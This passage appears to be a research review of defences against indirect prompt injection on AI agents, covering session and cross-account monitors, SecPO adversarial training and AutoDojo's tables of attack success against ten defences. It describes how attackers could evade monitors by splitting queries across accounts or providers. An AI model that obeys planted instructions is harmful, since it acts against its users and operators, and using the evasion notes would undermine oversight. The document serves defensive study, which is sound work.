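In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's successive drafts reach the agent through third parties, in the emails, web pages or files it reads. The operator's log contains ordinary requests from genuine users, so a detector that compares users' messages does not examine the drafts.

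*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which monitors text conversations for users trying to extract an application's hidden instructions. It links each message to the most similar earlier one in the same session and classifies the resulting pattern. In tests with multi-turn conversations, it caught every attack, with false-alarm rates of 1.3% to 3.4%. The paper does not cover attacks that arrive only through retrieved documents or tools, or attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

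An operator could compare the documents that agents read rather than the messages that users send, but a short search produces few distinct texts to compare. *AutoDojo* writes only six new texts for each attacker goal, while Lee and colleagues' detector needs 15 similar queries. Each text reaches the agent many times, but repeated text is weak evidence of an attack because many users' agents also read the same newsletter or hotel review.

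Detection is more likely to work when attackers develop their texts through their own accounts, because the model provider then sees every draft and can compare accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a related problem, in which users split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and submit each from a different account. The monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its requests together.

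| Ordinary traffic | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught by the grouping monitor | Attacks caught by a monitor that reads one conversation at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | about 2.4–3.1% | 81–87% | 75% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | about 1.5% | 66% | 55% |

Grouping helps, but the number of false alarms is a problem. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 ordinary ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse a request in about 400 of the ordinary conversations, which is more than the number of harmful ones. On a real service, attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so false alarms would outnumber them by an even larger factor.

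The monitor also detected people trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, because they reused variants of the same message across accounts. Someone refining a planted text through several accounts might leave similar traces. That risk would push a careful attacker to use another provider or a private model, and the remaining difficulty would be getting the attack to transfer to the target model.

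Monitors can miss planted instructions even when they have the relevant text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) rates monitors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On tasks split into harmless-looking parts, all nine models tested scored 0.03 to 0.09 higher when they saw the whole conversation instead of the latest message. Two ready-made safety filters scored 0.90 to 0.93 on those tasks, but only 0.80 and 0.63 on planted instructions.

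### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

An operator who can't reliably detect the search can try to make the model resist the attacks it finds. Adversarial training involves attacking a model while it learns and training it on the most effective attacks. *SecPO* applies this method to planted instructions.

Each training example has a user's instruction and some data, with an unrelated instruction planted in the data. An attacker model proposes eight versions of the planted instruction, the model being trained responds to each, and a grader picks the most effective version for the next round. After 30 rounds and 240 candidates, the model trains on the strongest text found. Across 19,157 examples, the search generates about 4.6 million candidates. The whole process took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers then reused the same texts to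 train the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without another search.

*SecPO* also changes what the training rewards. The model learns to prefer a good answer y⁺, which follows the user, to a bad answer y⁻, which follows the planted instruction. Training minimises −log σ(m), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and

m = β · [ log( π(y⁺|x′) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ].

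Here x′ is the input with the planted instruction, x is the same input without it, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and β is 0.1. Meta-SecAlign, the older defence, uses x′ in all four places, so it measures progress against the original model's response to the planted instruction, the behaviour that the training should remove.

The difference affects when learning slows down, because each example's influence on the model is proportional to σ(−m). Suppose a planted instruction shifted the original model's preference towards the bad answer by 50 on a log scale, and training has just undone that shift. Under the older formula, m is 5, so the example has only 0.7% of its maximum influence and the model almost stops learning from it. Under the new formula, m is 0 and the example still has 50% of its maximum influence, so the model keeps moving away from the bad answer.

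Training on strong attacks cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new formula cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Together, these changes explain why attacks broke 78.8% of AgentDojo cases with Meta-SecAlign but 8.8% with the SecPO-trained model. The model also remained useful, completing 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% before training.

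Planted instructions were harder to resist when they were on the same subject as the user's task, such as a request for a wrong diagnosis when the user wants a diagnosis. These succeeded in 12.3% of cases, down from 58.8% on the original model. The method also assumes that the software around the model correctly marks untrusted text. It requires training the model, so a company that rents a closed model depends on the provider to apply it.

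### Filters and limits on actions

Operators can add other defences without retraining the model. The simplest ones change the prompt. One adds a reminder to ignore instructions in tool results, and another, called spotlighting, puts markers around the untrusted text. Filters remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI check each sentence with a small classifier, and DataFilter uses a language model to remove planted instructions from the text.

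Four other designs restrict the agent's actions, so they don't have to recognise the planted text.

- **CaMeL** uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted content but can't call tools. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where every value in the call came from.
- **Progent** works out from the user's request which tool calls to permit. A language model updates these permissions as the task proceeds, and fixed rules enforce them.
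- **DRIFT** plans a sequence of actions from the user's request, and a language model checks each new action against the plan.
- **ROPE** tracks the origin of sensitive values, such as the account number in a payment, and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content and not from the user.

Such rules can also obstruct legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the correct account number is in the bill, which an outsider wrote. A rule against relying on outside documents blocks the genuine payment along with the fraudulent one, but an attacker could exploit an exception for bills.

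### Ten defences against an attacker who adapts

*AutoDojo* tested all ten defences with its search and with AgentDojo's fixed hand-written text. The table shows the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | Success of the fixed text | Success of AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
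| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

Testing a defense against a fixed text can be misleading. PIGuard blocked the fixed text in all 389 cases, which made it look safer than ROPE, but the search got past it in 109. PIGuard also removed harmless sentences that the agent needed, so the agent completed about a third fewer of its ordinary tasks.

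The search succeeded in at most 7.7% of cases against the four designs that restrict actions. CaMeL had a perfect score, but its agent completed only 15 of 57 ordinary tasks, and an agent that gets little done is also hard to misuse. The comparison is fairer with GPT-5.4 mini, for which the attack succeeded in 1.8% of cases against both CaMeL and ROPE. With that model, CaMeL's agent completed 52.6% of its tasks and ROPE's completed 66.7%.

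Progent and ROPE offer the best balance in the table, but Progent lost this advantage on AgentDyn, a second set of test environments with more open-ended tasks. There, Progent cut the share of tasks that the GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, the agent still completed 43.3%, and AutoDojo's success rate fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. The developers did not test CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new rules for each setting.

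Whether a defence is worth using also depends on the model, because an operator whose model already resists most attacks would lose a lot of useful work to prevent very few of them. On Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted nearly all of AutoDojo's texts, PIGuard reduced successful attacks from 7 to 3, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.2% to 47.4%.

The low figures warrant some caution. The search against Progent and DRIFT used a different supporting model from the final test, so an attacker who searched against the actual system could do better. Several of AutoDojo's developers also worked on ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard, although PIGuard's poor result doesn't suggest favouritism. The developers ran each test once, and one ordinary task accounts for 1.8 percentage points, so small differences between defences mean little.

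#### When the user leaves the action open

Agents with filters, like undefended ones, were most vulnerable when users left decisions to a document. The table shows AutoDojo's success rate on GPT-4o-mini with six of the defences.

| Defence | Request gives the action and all details | Agent must look up a detail | Document decides the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
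| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

The 24 cases in the last column come from only four user requests. AgentDyn has 114 such cases. Its success rate on undefended GPT-4o-mini was 26.1% when the request specified everything and 81.6% when the document decided the action. One of AgentDyn's three settings did not show this pattern.

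When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the genuine instructions come from the list, so a filter has to distinguish them from planted instructions that also appear in a document. Progent and DRIFT avoid this problem mostly by permitting only tools that read information, since the user's request names no other action. That stops the attack, but it can also stop the agent from doing what the list asks. Users can reduce the risk by stating the action in their request, with as many details as they know.

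### Evidence from deployed systems

The detection rates above come from test traffic and may differ on live services. Brown and colleagues cite one real case, in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against 30 targets and split the operation into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. The case shows that records of past sessions are useful, but we can't tell from one discovery how many similar operations went unnoticed.

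Decoy servers can record what strangers send to an exposed model. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports that one decoy received 31,639 arithmetic questions through its main text interface, such as what 7 times 8 is, and 5,592 requests to repeat something. These look like automated checks for a working model rather than searches for an attack, but they would trigger a detector that looks only for near-duplicates. An attacker would put planted text in documents that a particular agent reads, so a decoy of this kind reveals little about it.

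Operators could collect better evidence from their own logs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording series of nearly identical prompts within a session, and usage that repeatedly approaches a limit without exceeding it. To detect a search that uses planted text, an operator would also have to log the documents its agents read and look for successive versions of one text aimed at the same goal. Exact copies would suggest a fixed template rather than a search.

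To show whether detection works, an operator would need to publish how many searches it detected, how many queries each had made before it was detected, whether any had already succeeded, and how many ordinary users it flagged by mistake. The operator can't tell from its logs how many searches it missed, but it could estimate this by hiring testers to run searches on the live service without warning the monitoring team, and publish the share that the team caught.
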